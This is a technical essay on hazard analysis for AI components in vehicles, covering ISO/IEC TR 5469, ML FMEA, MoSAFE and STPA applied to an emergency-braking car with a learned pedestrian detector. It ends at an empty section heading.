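ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from a report for all industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as ISO/IEC TR 5469. When it came out in January 2024, the established functional-safety standards did not deal with AI, and some of them forbade it. The report contains information and no binding requirements. It covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

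- The AI can be part of the safety function, like a pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes.
- A conventional safety function can guard equipment that an AI controls, for example by cutting the power to a robot arm when somebody opens the gate.
- Engineers can use AI as a tool for designing and developing a safety function.

Two ratings then indicate how hard the safety case will be. The *usage level* depends on what the AI can affect. At level A the AI is part of the safety-related system, at level B engineers use it only during development, at level C it is outside the safety function but can still influence it indirectly, and at level D it cannot influence it at all. Levels A and B are each split in two according to whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The *technology class* depends on whether existing safety standards are enough. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework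 for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the classes by whether engineers can develop and review a system with existing techniques: fully for class I, only partly for class II, and not at all for class III. The AEB detector would be at level A1, the most demanding, and probably in class II.

A team that can't directly show compliance with existing standards can use the report's "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it (training, for a network), and processing new inputs into outputs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes how this worked in the draft. For each stage, the team chooses desirable properties, such as robustness, then identifies the questions each property raises, the methods that address them, and the acceptance criteria. Those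 criteria can apply to single pixels, images, sequences of images or whole datasets, with sequences mattering most for emergency braking.

A system's usage level depends on the design around it. Flehmig and colleagues built an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread in an enclosed space while a ship refuels, so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional system closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The researchers rate the AI system at level D because it has no influence on the shutdown. The rating seems fair, but the forecasts could still contribute to an accident. Both systems can use the same hydrogen sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong readings, and an operator who trusts a reassuring forecast may wait too long to act. The designers of the AEB car can't easily copy this arrangement because, as Flehmig and colleagues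 note, a conventional controller may be unable to handle image data reliably.

KAN, a German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, makes a good objection to the draft's usage levels in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. The levels leave out the actual risk of the whole system, so an AI that stops a toy train and an AI that stops a lorry could both be at level A1. ISO/PAS 8800 largely avoids this problem because it doesn't use the levels or classes directly. It applies wherever the AI has to meet a safety requirement, and that requirement comes from a hazard analysis of the vehicle.

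ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will cover the same three uses of AI and extend the third to tools that verify safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the series also covers security threats that can affect safety. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft under development, so engineers who wanted cross-industry guidance had to rely on the 2024 report.

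### Working forwards from the training pipeline

TR 5469 recommends a *process FMEA* for training. This is the version of FMEA that factories use, in which the rows are steps in making a product and not parts of the product. The report gives little guidance on how to do it. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, published in 2025, supply a template. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. They divide the pipeline into eleven steps and list failures and countermeasures for each, of which this table gives a selection:

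| Step | What can go wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request is incomplete, or takes so long that the season has changed | Define the problem clearly, consult domain experts, state the season and time of day |
| 2. Collect data | The recordings lack variety | Sample widely, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | Camera and radar clocks disagree, or data packets go missing | Time stamps, retransmission, cross-checks between sensors |
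| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records or badly calibrated sensors go unnoticed | Automatic checks of format, outliers and calibration |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values, wrong scaling | Standard cleaning procedures, a record of every change |
| 6. Train model | The network memorises its examples, or learns too little from them | Repeated tests on held-out data, monitoring during training |
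| 7. Tune model | The chosen settings work only on familiar data | A separate validation set |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Several metrics, and a study of individual errors |
| 9. Deploy model | Performance drops and there is no way back | Logging, rollback to an earlier version, no learning on the road |
| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative, or derives from the training data | Independent data, tests in the real world |
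| 11. Analyse feedback | The world drifts away from the training data | Drift monitoring, safety indicators, regular retraining |

The order of steps 9 and 10 looks odd for a car, since a carmaker should validate the network before any customer drives with it. The order makes sense only if a team takes "deploy" to mean installing the network in test vehicles.

Schmitt and colleagues keep the usual scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. The team adds the effects on its own product. Two rows for the AEB detector might look like this, with invented scores on five-point scales:

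| Step | Failure of the network | Cause in the pipeline | Effect on the car | Severity × occurrence × detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Preprocess data | Treats dark figures as background | Annotators couldn't see some pedestrians in dark images and left them unlabelled | Does not brake | 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 | A second team relabels a sample with the help of infrared images |
| 1 and 2. Request and collect data | Misses pedestrians at night | The request set no minimum for night scenes, and the test cars drove mostly by day | Brakes late or not at all | 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 | Set minimum numbers for each light level and count before training |

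The template has no separate step for labelling, so the first row belongs under step 5, where Schmitt and colleagues mention cleaning labels. This row scores higher than the second because its error is much harder to detect. Anyone can count night scenes, but if the same annotators also label the test set, they will leave pedestrians unlabelled there too. The test will then score the network as correct when it ignores one of these pedestrians and record a false alarm when it detects one. An engineer who tunes the network to reduce false alarms would make the problem worse.

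The scores are less reliable than they would be in a factory. Nearly every row for a pedestrian detector ends with the car failing to brake, so the severity scores barely differ. A factory can base occurrence scores on thousands of identical parts, but a carmaker trains few networks and has to guess. Schmitt and colleagues concede that machine-learning engineers already know most of the countermeasures, and they leave a worked application to a later paper. For now the template is best seen as a checklist, which has some value because teams usually apply these measures after a network has performed badly, whereas a team using the template would consider them beforehand.

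### Working backwards from the crash

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), a method from 2024, traces hazardous vehicle behaviour back to component errors. One missed image is usually harmless because the car can brake a little harder afterwards, so MoSAFE analyses patterns of errors over time.

In its main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and to stop five metres short after 15 seconds. Engineers interrupt the braking in a mathematical model of the car, which assumes the worst case, that the car speeds up during the interruption. They then calculate how long the braking has to be missing, in total, before a crash of each severity class becomes possible:

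| Total interruption | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Collision of severity S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |

One long interruption is at least as dangerous as several short ones with the same total duration, so a single calculation covers every possible sequence.

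Engineers then trace the interruption back through the software. The planner stops braking when the tracker lists no vehicle ahead. The tracker links detections from one image to the next and keeps an object on its list through a few misses, so it can make up for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. At ten images a second, interrupted braking can therefore cause a collision only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 images. Engineers deliberately count any 19 misses as dangerous, even scattered ones that might do no harm, to keep the estimate conservative.

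This gives an upper bound on the rate of crashes, where $k$ is the number of misses and $n$ the number of images in an approach:

$$\text{crashes per km} \le \text{approaches per km} \times P(\text{at least } k \text{ misses in } n \text{ images})$$

Suppose such an approach happens once every 100 km, and the carmaker's acceptance criterion allows one crash of this kind per 10 million km. The probability on the right must then be at most one in 100,000. This gives the component team a testable requirement derived from the hazard.

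The method's developers checked the model against a real driving-software stack, including a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe for this car. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model's prediction was therefore conservative, as intended. But the developers based the requirement on the simulator's figure instead, limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 images. This is less rigorous, because no collisions in 100 runs with 23 misses is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. A threshold of 17 misses would have been easier to defend.

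MoSAFE also needs software whose modules exchange information that people can interpret, such as the distance to the car ahead. Some newer driving systems consist mostly of neural networks that pass each other long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. In such a system, engineers can't specify which patterns in the data passed between modules are dangerous.

### Where the trace breaks down

Few teams measure runs of misses. Most measure average accuracy, and an average does not correspond to any particular hazard. Take a detector that misses 7% of images, the limit for SMIRK, and apply the threshold of 24 misses in 56 images. If the misses were independent, the chance of reaching the threshold in a given approach would be about one in ten trillion. If they were bunched as unfavourably as possible, with exactly 24 in some approaches and none in the others, the chance would be

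$$0.07 \times \frac{56}{24} = 16\%$$

Both detectors have the same average score. Real detectors lie somewhere between the two, and the average doesn't show where. It also counts a miss at 80 metres, when there is plenty of time, the same as a miss at 20 metres. A team can fix much of this by measuring sequences separately for each distance and light level, if it has enough recordings of each.

The backward trace stops at the network because engineers can't read it the way they read the tracker's code, so MoSAFE treats the network as a source of random errors. The team divides driving conditions into groups, measures the rate of dangerous patterns in each group, and weights each rate by how often that group occurs on the road.

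On this basis the method's developers argue that finding triggering conditions, which ISO 21448 requires, may be neither feasible nor necessary. The cause of a miss might be image noise that nobody could describe in words. To prove that a dark coat caused a miss, engineers would need a second image that differed only in the coat. The developers argue that if the measured rates are low enough in every group, the car is safe whatever the causes are. This argument is persuasive for estimating risk, but less so for reducing it. A team that knows only that the rate is too high in the dark doesn't know whether to collect more images of dark coats or better street scenes. The measured rates also depend on how the team grouped the conditions, and grouping them well requires some idea of what the triggers are.

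The forward trace also stops at the network. An FMEA row records that missing labels *could* make the network ignore dark figures, but to find out whether they did, the team would have to correct the labels, retrain, and compare. It would have to repeat each comparison because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters, so two runs on identical data produce networks with somewhat different mistakes. Testing ten suspected flaws with five runs each, plus five runs on the original data, takes 55 training runs. Scarce night scenes and missing labels may do more damage together than separately, and testing the flaws in pairs as well would take another 225 runs. Few companies would pay for that with a large network, and the results would cover only the suspected flaws.

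A team will probably correct the labels and add night scenes at the same time, retrain once, and check on new recordings whether dangerous runs of misses have become rarer. If they have, the car is safer, but the team can't tell which change helped.

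## How STPA finds unsafe control

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control. For the AEB car, the analyst asks who or what can make the car brake, when braking or not braking would be dangerous, and what could lead the driver or the software to do the dangerous thing. The analysis treats the neural network as one of the software's sources of information. The analyst can therefore study the consequences of the network's mistakes even when, as often happens, the traces through data and training can't explain them.

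### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built STPA on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP explains an accident as the result of inadequate control, rather than as the chain of failures described by older models. Safety depends on constraints, such as cars keeping their distance from pedestrians, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible don't enforce them. This can happen because a part breaks, or because parts that all work as intended interact in an unsafe way.

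The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the main practical guide to the method, gives examples of unsafe control. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs so that its software could shut off the engines at touchdown. The sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed the cars.

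*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor when an unexpected reaction began to produce gas. A protective device closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. Everyone involved had thought the reaction was impossible because scientists had once shown that the catalyst didn't react with the liquid used to warm up the reactor. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

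STAMP counts managers and regulators as controllers too, so it can describe almost any accident as inadequate control after the fact. That makes it hard to refute as a theory. Its practical value depends on whether it helps analysts find problems beforehand, which is what STPA is for. Leveson also defines "risk" unusually in STAMP, by how well the controls enforce the constraints rather than by probability and severity. An STPA of the AEB car therefore lists things that must not happen, without estimating how often they will happen.

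### The process model

The basic unit of the analysis is a control loop, in which a *controller* sends *control actions* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* from it. The controller uses the feedback to update its *process model*, which is its picture of the world, and a *control algorithm* uses this model to choose the next action. A human controller's process model is usually called a mental model.

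The AEB car's brake controller is ordinary code with a small process model. The model might include the type of object in the car's path, the distance to it, the closing speed, and whether the driver is already braking. The control algorithm could be a single rule, such as braking fully when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. The learned detector is in the feedback path, between the camera and the controller.

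Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the network doesn't detect them. The controller receives an empty list of objects, records that the path is clear, and correctly follows its rule not to brake when the path is clear. The controller's only information about the road comes from its feedback, so the detector's error becomes an error in the controller's process model. Similarly, a false detection adds a nonexistent pedestrian to the process model.

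A missed detection is harder to deal with than a broken cable. If the cable breaks, messages stop arriving, and the controller can detect that. After a missed detection, the message arrives on time and in the right format, and it is identical to the one an empty road would produce. The tracker can compensate for a few misses, but not if the network has never detected the pedestrian.

Many process models would be safer with an "unknown" value. If the path can be "unknown" as well as "occupied" or "clear", the controller can, for example, warn the driver when the camera is dazzled or the data is old. With only "occupied" and "clear", the programmer has to choose a default for these cases, and "clear" is tempting because it avoids needless braking.

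### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps. In the first step, the people with a stake in the system list the *losses* they want to prevent. These can include anything they value, such as a company's reputation. The analyst then lists the *hazards*, in STPA's narrow sense of system states that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Turning each hazard around gives a *system-level constraint*. For the AEB car the result might be:

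| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Losses | L-1: People die or suffer injuries. L-2: The car or other property suffers damage. |
| Hazards | H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects in its path [L-1, L-2]. H-2: The car slows sharply although its path is clear [L-1, L-2]. |
| Constraints | SC-1: The car must keep a safe distance from people and objects in its path [H-1]. SC-2: The car must not slow sharply while its path is clear [H-2]. SC-3: If the car gets too close to a person, it must reduce its speed as much as possible before impact [H-1]. |

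The second hazard shows why the definition mentions a worst-case environment. Sharp braking on an empty road at night usually harms nobody, but it can cause a crash if a lorry is following closely. The carmaker can control whether the car brakes unnecessarily but not how closely the lorry follows, so the braking is the hazard and the lorry is part of the environment.

Writing "the network misses a pedestrian" as a hazard would be a mistake. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components at this stage because an analyst who starts with one cause is likely to overlook the others. A team that starts from the network's misses may never ask what happens when a correct detection arrives too late.

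Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, analysed emergency braking for a driverless car. They first sorted the things the car might hit into groups such as vehicles, pedestrians and stationary objects. They then realised that the wind can blow a stationary object, such as a dustbin, down the road, so they settled on two groups, objects that can move and objects that can't.

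### Step 2: the control structure

The analyst next draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher up, arrows pointing down stand for control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. The diagram shows what the controllers can do, without assuming that anyone obeys them. Here is a simple control structure for an AEB car that belongs to a delivery company, written as a table:

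| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Development organisation, fleet operator | Approves car models, orders recalls | Test reports, accident reports |
| Development organisation | Brake controller, detector | Releases software and retrained networks, restricts when the AEB operates | Test results, recordings from cars, complaints |
| Fleet operator | Drivers, cars | Trains drivers, assigns routes and shifts, has cars serviced | Drivers' reports, repair bills |
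| Driver | Car, including the AEB | Steers, brakes, accelerates, switches the AEB off | View of the road, warnings, the feel of the car |
| Brake controller | Brakes | Commands partial or full braking, releases the brakes | Objects from the camera and network, radar distances, wheel speed |

The driver and the brake controller both control the brakes, and the driver also has authority over the brake controller. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) likewise puts the driver at the top of its AEB diagram, with the brake and throttle controllers in the middle. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) includes higher levels for a self-driving car under test, with the engineering team, programme management and state law above the safety driver.

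If the detector chose the braking itself, it would be a controller. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) uses an adapted version of STPA to analyse an AEB system in which the learned component has this role.

Drawing the control structure can expose a problem before the analysis itself begins, for example in the feedback to the development organisation. Drivers complain when the car brakes needlessly. But a driver who brakes in time for a pedestrian the network missed usually doesn't know about the miss, so doesn't report it. The development organisation therefore hears a lot about needless braking and little about missed pedestrians. If it responds to complaints by making the network less sensitive, it will cause more misses. One remedy is to have the car save a recording whenever the driver brakes hard and the network has reported nothing. Engineers can test this on a track in an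 afternoon.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The table below has one row for each of the four types. A full entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to the hazard. In the table, the first column gives the type, the headings give the controller and its action, and the cells give the context and the hazard.

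| Type | Brake controller: commands braking | Driver: presses the brake pedal | Development organisation: releases a retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | A pedestrian is in the car's path and a collision is near [H-1] | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the AEB is not braking [H-1] | Recordings show that the current network misses pedestrians at dusk [H-1] |
| Provided | The path is clear [H-2]; or a pedestrian is in the path and the command is too weak to stop the car [H-1] | The path is clear [H-2] | The new network misses pedestrians whom the old one found [H-1] |
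| Too early, too late or out of order | The remaining distance is already shorter than the stopping distance [H-1] | The last moment to stop in time has passed [H-1] | Tests at dusk are still under way [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian [H-1]; or it continues after the path has cleared [H-2] | The driver lifts their foot when the AEB has begun only partial braking [H-1] | Not applicable, because a release has no duration |

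Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts, and the method doesn't guarantee a complete list of those. The contexts in this table are broad, though. "A pedestrian is in the car's path" covers pedestrians who wear dark coats or carnival costumes or carry mirrors, so the analyst doesn't need to have thought of any of these cases at this stage.

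An analyst cannot remove an entry from the table because a safeguard exists. The brake controller's failure to brake stays in even though the driver could step in, because in the worst case the driver doesn't. This closes a gap in methods that rate a hazard by how well a driver can control it.

The wording of the context is especially important for a learned detector. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context must describe the real state of the world, not the controller's picture of it. Gautham and colleagues break this rule in their first entry, in which the AEB does not brake when an object is approaching *and the AEB detects an imminent collision*. Their corresponding constraint requires the AEB to brake in those circumstances. A car that hit a pedestrian because its detector never found them would still satisfy that constraint. Some of their other entries omit the detection condition,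 so their analysis doesn't ignore the problem altogether, but a supplier who had to meet only the first constraint could do so with a very poor detector.

Sharma and colleagues word the same entry better. In their version, the AEB does not command braking when the car, whatever its sensors report, is closer to an object than the distance at which emergency braking should begin.

Each unsafe control action becomes a constraint on its controller. Thomas gives templates, such as "Controller X shall provide CMD Y within F seconds of G". For the AEB car, one constraint would be that the brake controller must command braking before the remaining distance falls below the stopping distance. Where a number isn't known yet, the handbook has "TBD" (to be determined) for the engineers to fill in.

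### Step 4: loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general causes of unsafe control actions: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or a wrong process model. The process model can be wrong because the controller misinterprets feedback, or because the feedback is incorrect, late, missing or was never designed into the system.

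They also warn against listing single causes, such as "sensor failure", without explaining how they lead to the hazard, because this makes dangerous combinations easy to miss. The four scenarios below are for the AEB car. The first three use invented figures, and the fourth comes from Gautham and colleagues' simulation.

A pedestrian in a dark coat crosses in front of a dark hedge at dusk. The network doesn't detect them, the process model records a clear path, and the brake controller doesn't brake. Engineers could set a stricter requirement on the network. The control structure also includes feedback from the radar, so they could require the brake controller to start partial braking within 0.3 seconds whenever the radar reports an object in the car's path less than two seconds from collision, even if the network reports nothing. To test this, they replay recorded approaches, delete the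 network's detections, and measure when the braking starts.

At 50 km/h the car is 27.8 metres from the pedestrian when two seconds remain, and it covers another 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², the speed at impact is

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 23.6} \approx 7.2 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 26 km/h. The pedestrian is much more likely to survive that than an impact at 50 km/h. The price is some needless braking, because radars also pick up echoes from bridges and manhole covers. The team therefore has to test the same rule on long recordings of clear roads, to see how often it violates the constraint against braking for nothing. The rule also does nothing for a pedestrian whom the radar misses too.

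**Late feedback.** This time the network finds the pedestrian in the first image, but the tracker waits for three images in a row before it reports an object, to avoid braking for momentary errors. The street is crowded, so the software that combines camera and radar data is also running slowly. The process model still shows a clear path when the car should already be braking. No component has failed, and a test of the network alone would count the detection as a success.

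With full braking, the car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out at that distance and the feedback arrives 0.3 seconds later than planned, the car hits them at 29 km/h. A testable constraint would be that object data must reach the brake controller within 0.2 seconds of the pedestrian becoming visible. It would also require the controller to treat the path as unknown and warn the driver if the newest data is older than that. At ten images a second, the tracker's wait for three images plus processing time would exceed the 0.2-second limit, so the team would have to shorten the wait or use a faster camera. Engineers can check the rest of the constraint by deliberately delaying messages.

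In a test of this kind, Gautham and colleagues flooded the simulated car's internal network with extra messages, which delayed the distance and speed data going to the AEB controller. A monitor that checked message timing detected the problem well before one that checked the controller's decisions.

**A driver who relies on the AEB too much.** A delivery driver has used the car for a year. The AEB has braked correctly several times in daylight, and the driver now believes that it brakes for everyone. One evening the driver looks down at the next address, the network misses a pedestrian, and neither the driver nor the AEB brakes. In STPA's terms, the driver's mental model is wrong because the feedback was incomplete. The driver has seen the AEB work, but the car has never indicated that it detects people less well in the dark.

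When the light falls below the level at which the network has met its requirement, the car must tell the driver within two seconds that pedestrian braking is limited. Engineers can easily test this part of the remedy by dimming the lights in a garage. To test whether drivers will act on the message, they need a constraint on the driver and the car together. It might require that at least 95% of experienced users in a driving simulator brake for a pedestrian the car ignores. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs to test 59 drivers with no failures, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. I would be surprised if any warning light passed such a test, and people in a simulator are probably more alert than people at the end of a shift. The fleet operator may have more effective control actions, such as schedules that don't require drivers to read addresses while moving.

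Another controller can also counteract a correct braking command. In Gautham and colleagues' model, a separate speed controller operates the throttle and uses a status signal to detect when the AEB is braking. When they corrupted the signal, the speed controller kept accelerating while the AEB braked, and the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. They derived three constraints from this scenario: the AEB must update the signal whenever it brakes, the speed controller must release the throttle whenever the signal shows braking, and message delays on the car's internal network must stay within an acceptable limit. A monitor on the AEB controller detected the violation before the gap became unsafe.

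### When to stop, and what remains

Some authors count a fifth step, usually the derivation of safety requirements. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) says that STPA typically has five steps, of which causal scenarios are the fourth. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, includes the requirements in the fourth step, and Leveson and Thomas derive constraints throughout. The numbering does not affect the result as long as someone writes the requirements.

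Knowing when to stop looking for scenarios is harder. Berger, who works at the Finnish research centre VTT, finds the handbook's account of this step rather vague. Sharma and colleagues drew up twelve scenarios and found that the causes began to repeat after three, so they kept a few generic scenarios and dropped the more detailed ones. They then went through the sensors, controller, brakes and vehicle in turn, asking how each one's information or action could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed. This method is quick and systematic, and they hope to automate it, but it encourages the kind of list that Leveson and Thomas warn against. "Incorrect information from the sensors" is true of every missed pedestrian, so it does little to help an engineer identify specific causes such as dusk, hedges or coats.

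Sharma and colleagues make the better point that assumptions are part of the residual risk. Theirs include that the AEB receives predictions of where nearby objects are going, and that every component works correctly and is well maintained. The first is a large assumption in a car with a learned detector. They list a fault in image processing as a possible cause of a wrong prediction, but give it only one line. Nobody checked whether the assumptions about the catalyst at Moerdijk still held. A team that records its assumptions can at least make that check later.

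### SAE J3307 and the 2026 audit

Until the engineering society SAE International issued standard J3307 on 25 March 2025, a team could call almost any analysis STPA. The standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), is 42 pages long and defines the terms, the steps and the documents that a team must produce. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that it gives the objectives, activities and required results for each part of the four steps. The standard also covers the participants, their facilitator and a written plan for the analysis. A companion document, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), gives advice on how to do the work.

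Mark Vernacchia, formerly of General Motors, chaired the group that wrote the standard. Its members came from carmakers, Waymo, Zoox, Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration and MIT, among others. The work took five years. Vernacchia (2025) recalls in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* that the group modelled the text on SAE's existing standard for FMEA. This helped when a committee member objected that the document should be only a recommended practice.

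A government or carmaker can now write J3307 into a contract, and an auditor can check whether the supplier has complied. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, report one such audit, presented in March 2026. It covered a single government-funded project, in which a talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what its sponsor expected. The auditors read the team's documents, interviewed people and scored the project on 70 items, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed":

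| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

That is 12 points out of a possible 204. The team had used the vocabulary of STPA without carrying out most of the activities. According to Thomas and Young, the main causes were that the team had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for the analysis. They point out that the standard didn't exist until March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Some of the zeros may also reflect missing paperwork, since the standard requires a document for each part of the work and the auditors found several completed activities without the expected evidence.

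One project can't show how common these mistakes are. Thomas also co-developed STPA and teaches it, so some caution is warranted about a diagnosis that blames the lack of training and facilitators. But the scores support the auditors' view that the project is no evidence against STPA, because the team had hardly tried it. Thomas and Young contrast the project with the work of the US Air Force, which trained a team, gave it a facilitator, and completed an STPA in one to two weeks, before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

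## How STPA has been adapted to learned components

In the last step of STPA, an analyst explains why a controller might take an unsafe action. If the controller is ordinary code, the cause may be a bad rule for choosing actions or an inaccurate model of the world, and the analyst can inspect both. In a trained network that chooses actions, the analyst can't read the rules or the model. Most adaptations of STPA for such networks keep its reasoning about control but apply it to the people and software around the network. RL-STPA, a method from 2026, examines the network itself and replaces much of that reasoning with tests.

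### Where the analyst gets stuck

The AEB car avoids the worst of this problem because its network only detects pedestrians and readable code decides when to brake. An analyst can therefore treat a missed pedestrian as wrong feedback. If a carmaker instead trains a single network to turn camera images directly into brake pressure, the analyst can still list losses and hazards, and failing to brake for a pedestrian is still an unsafe control action. But the analyst can't tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and still didn't brake. The team needs better images or a better camera to fix the first failure, but has to change what the training rewards to fix the second.

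Zimmermann (2022), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, found that the neural network used by openpilot, an open-source driving program, was hard to express in loss scenarios because it was a black box.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that treating the network as a table of inputs and outputs and checking every entry quickly becomes intractable when the inputs and actions vary continuously. Even ten sensor readings with ten levels each give ten billion combinations, and one lidar scan contains far more than ten readings.

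### Analysing the people who build the network

The control structure for the AEB car had a single entry for the development organisation. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) divide the organisation into teams and analyse what each team controls. They applied the STPA handbook to three AI systems and turned the results into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

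| System | Learned part | Who makes the final decision | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, under development in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A doctor | Death or injury of a baby, the doctor's reputation, patients' privacy |
| Insulin dosing by an artificial pancreas, under development in Canada | Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards | The system itself | Death or injury of the patient, comfort and autonomy, money |
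| Storyboards for videos | Generative text-to-image models, some of them transformers | An artist | Creativity, diversity, quality |

The paper draws three boundaries for each of its three systems, with a control diagram for each boundary. Together, the nine diagrams cover data collection, model development and use. In the data-collection diagrams, the controllers are mostly people, such as a data-processing team, and the process they control is the dataset.

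In one unsafe control action for the sepsis system, the data-processing team selects clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, such as a record of a blood culture order. A model trained on such variables could score very well in tests, because babies whose doctors suspect sepsis often have it. It would be nearly useless on the ward, where it needs to raise the alarm before the doctor becomes suspicious. An analyst can find this flaw without interpreting the model.

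Many of the causes they found were organisational. Developers of image models often use datasets that another group collected and processed, and they have no channel for reporting problems to that group. A responsible-AI analyst may not have time to review a dataset before launch. On the sepsis ward, a doctor who doesn't understand why an alarm went off may order the wrong test.

Rismani and colleagues report that the concepts and steps of STPA carried over readily, with a few changes. The main one concerns losses. Engineers broadly agree that a plane crash is a loss, but there is no such agreement about a storyboard tool that makes everyone's drawings look alike. PHASE therefore directs analysts to published lists of algorithmic harms, to regulations, and to the people affected. It sorts losses into safety-critical, performance-related and "sociotechnical" ones, such as the loss of privacy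 or autonomy. It also groups unsafe control actions by where they come from:

- a controller that malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that releases too little;
- a poor design decision or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a filter that blocks harmful images;
- poor communication, such as developers who receive the wrong safety requirements.

An AI system's position in the diagram depends on how people use it. If doctors may ignore the sepsis alarm, it is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it constrains their decisions and belongs above them. The same software can therefore need different analyses in different hospitals.

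PHASE is much weaker on the network itself. Rismani and colleagues concede that developers don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what a model learns, and that this limits any boundary drawn around the model. For a reinforcement-learning agent that doses insulin, they suggest treating its reward model as the control algorithm. That seems wrong for a trained network. The reward model scores doses during training, but the network's parameters determine the dose a patient receives. That dose may differ from the one the reward model would score highest, especially for a patient unlike those in the training data, so an analyst who reviews only the reward function has not checked the network's dosing.

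The evidence for PHASE comes mostly from its designers' experience. The lead author carried out the analyses, co-authors and subject experts checked them, and four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. Nobody compared the results with those of another method or checked whether the hazards identified later caused harm. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that control and feedback poorly describe how people make decisions together.

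DeepSTPA is a 2023 adaptation whose developers surveyed 31 papers on STPA for learned systems and set out to fill two gaps. It extends the control loops to data collection and training, much as PHASE does, and models the network layer by layer to look for root causes. The case study was an emergency-braking system. Modelling the layers helps only if an engineer can describe what each layer does. That is plausible for the early layers of an image network, which tend to respond to edges and textures; an engineer can reason about how dusk affects an edge, for example. It is harder for the later layers, which combine those edges into something like a pedestrian.

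### Designing controllers around an unreliable component

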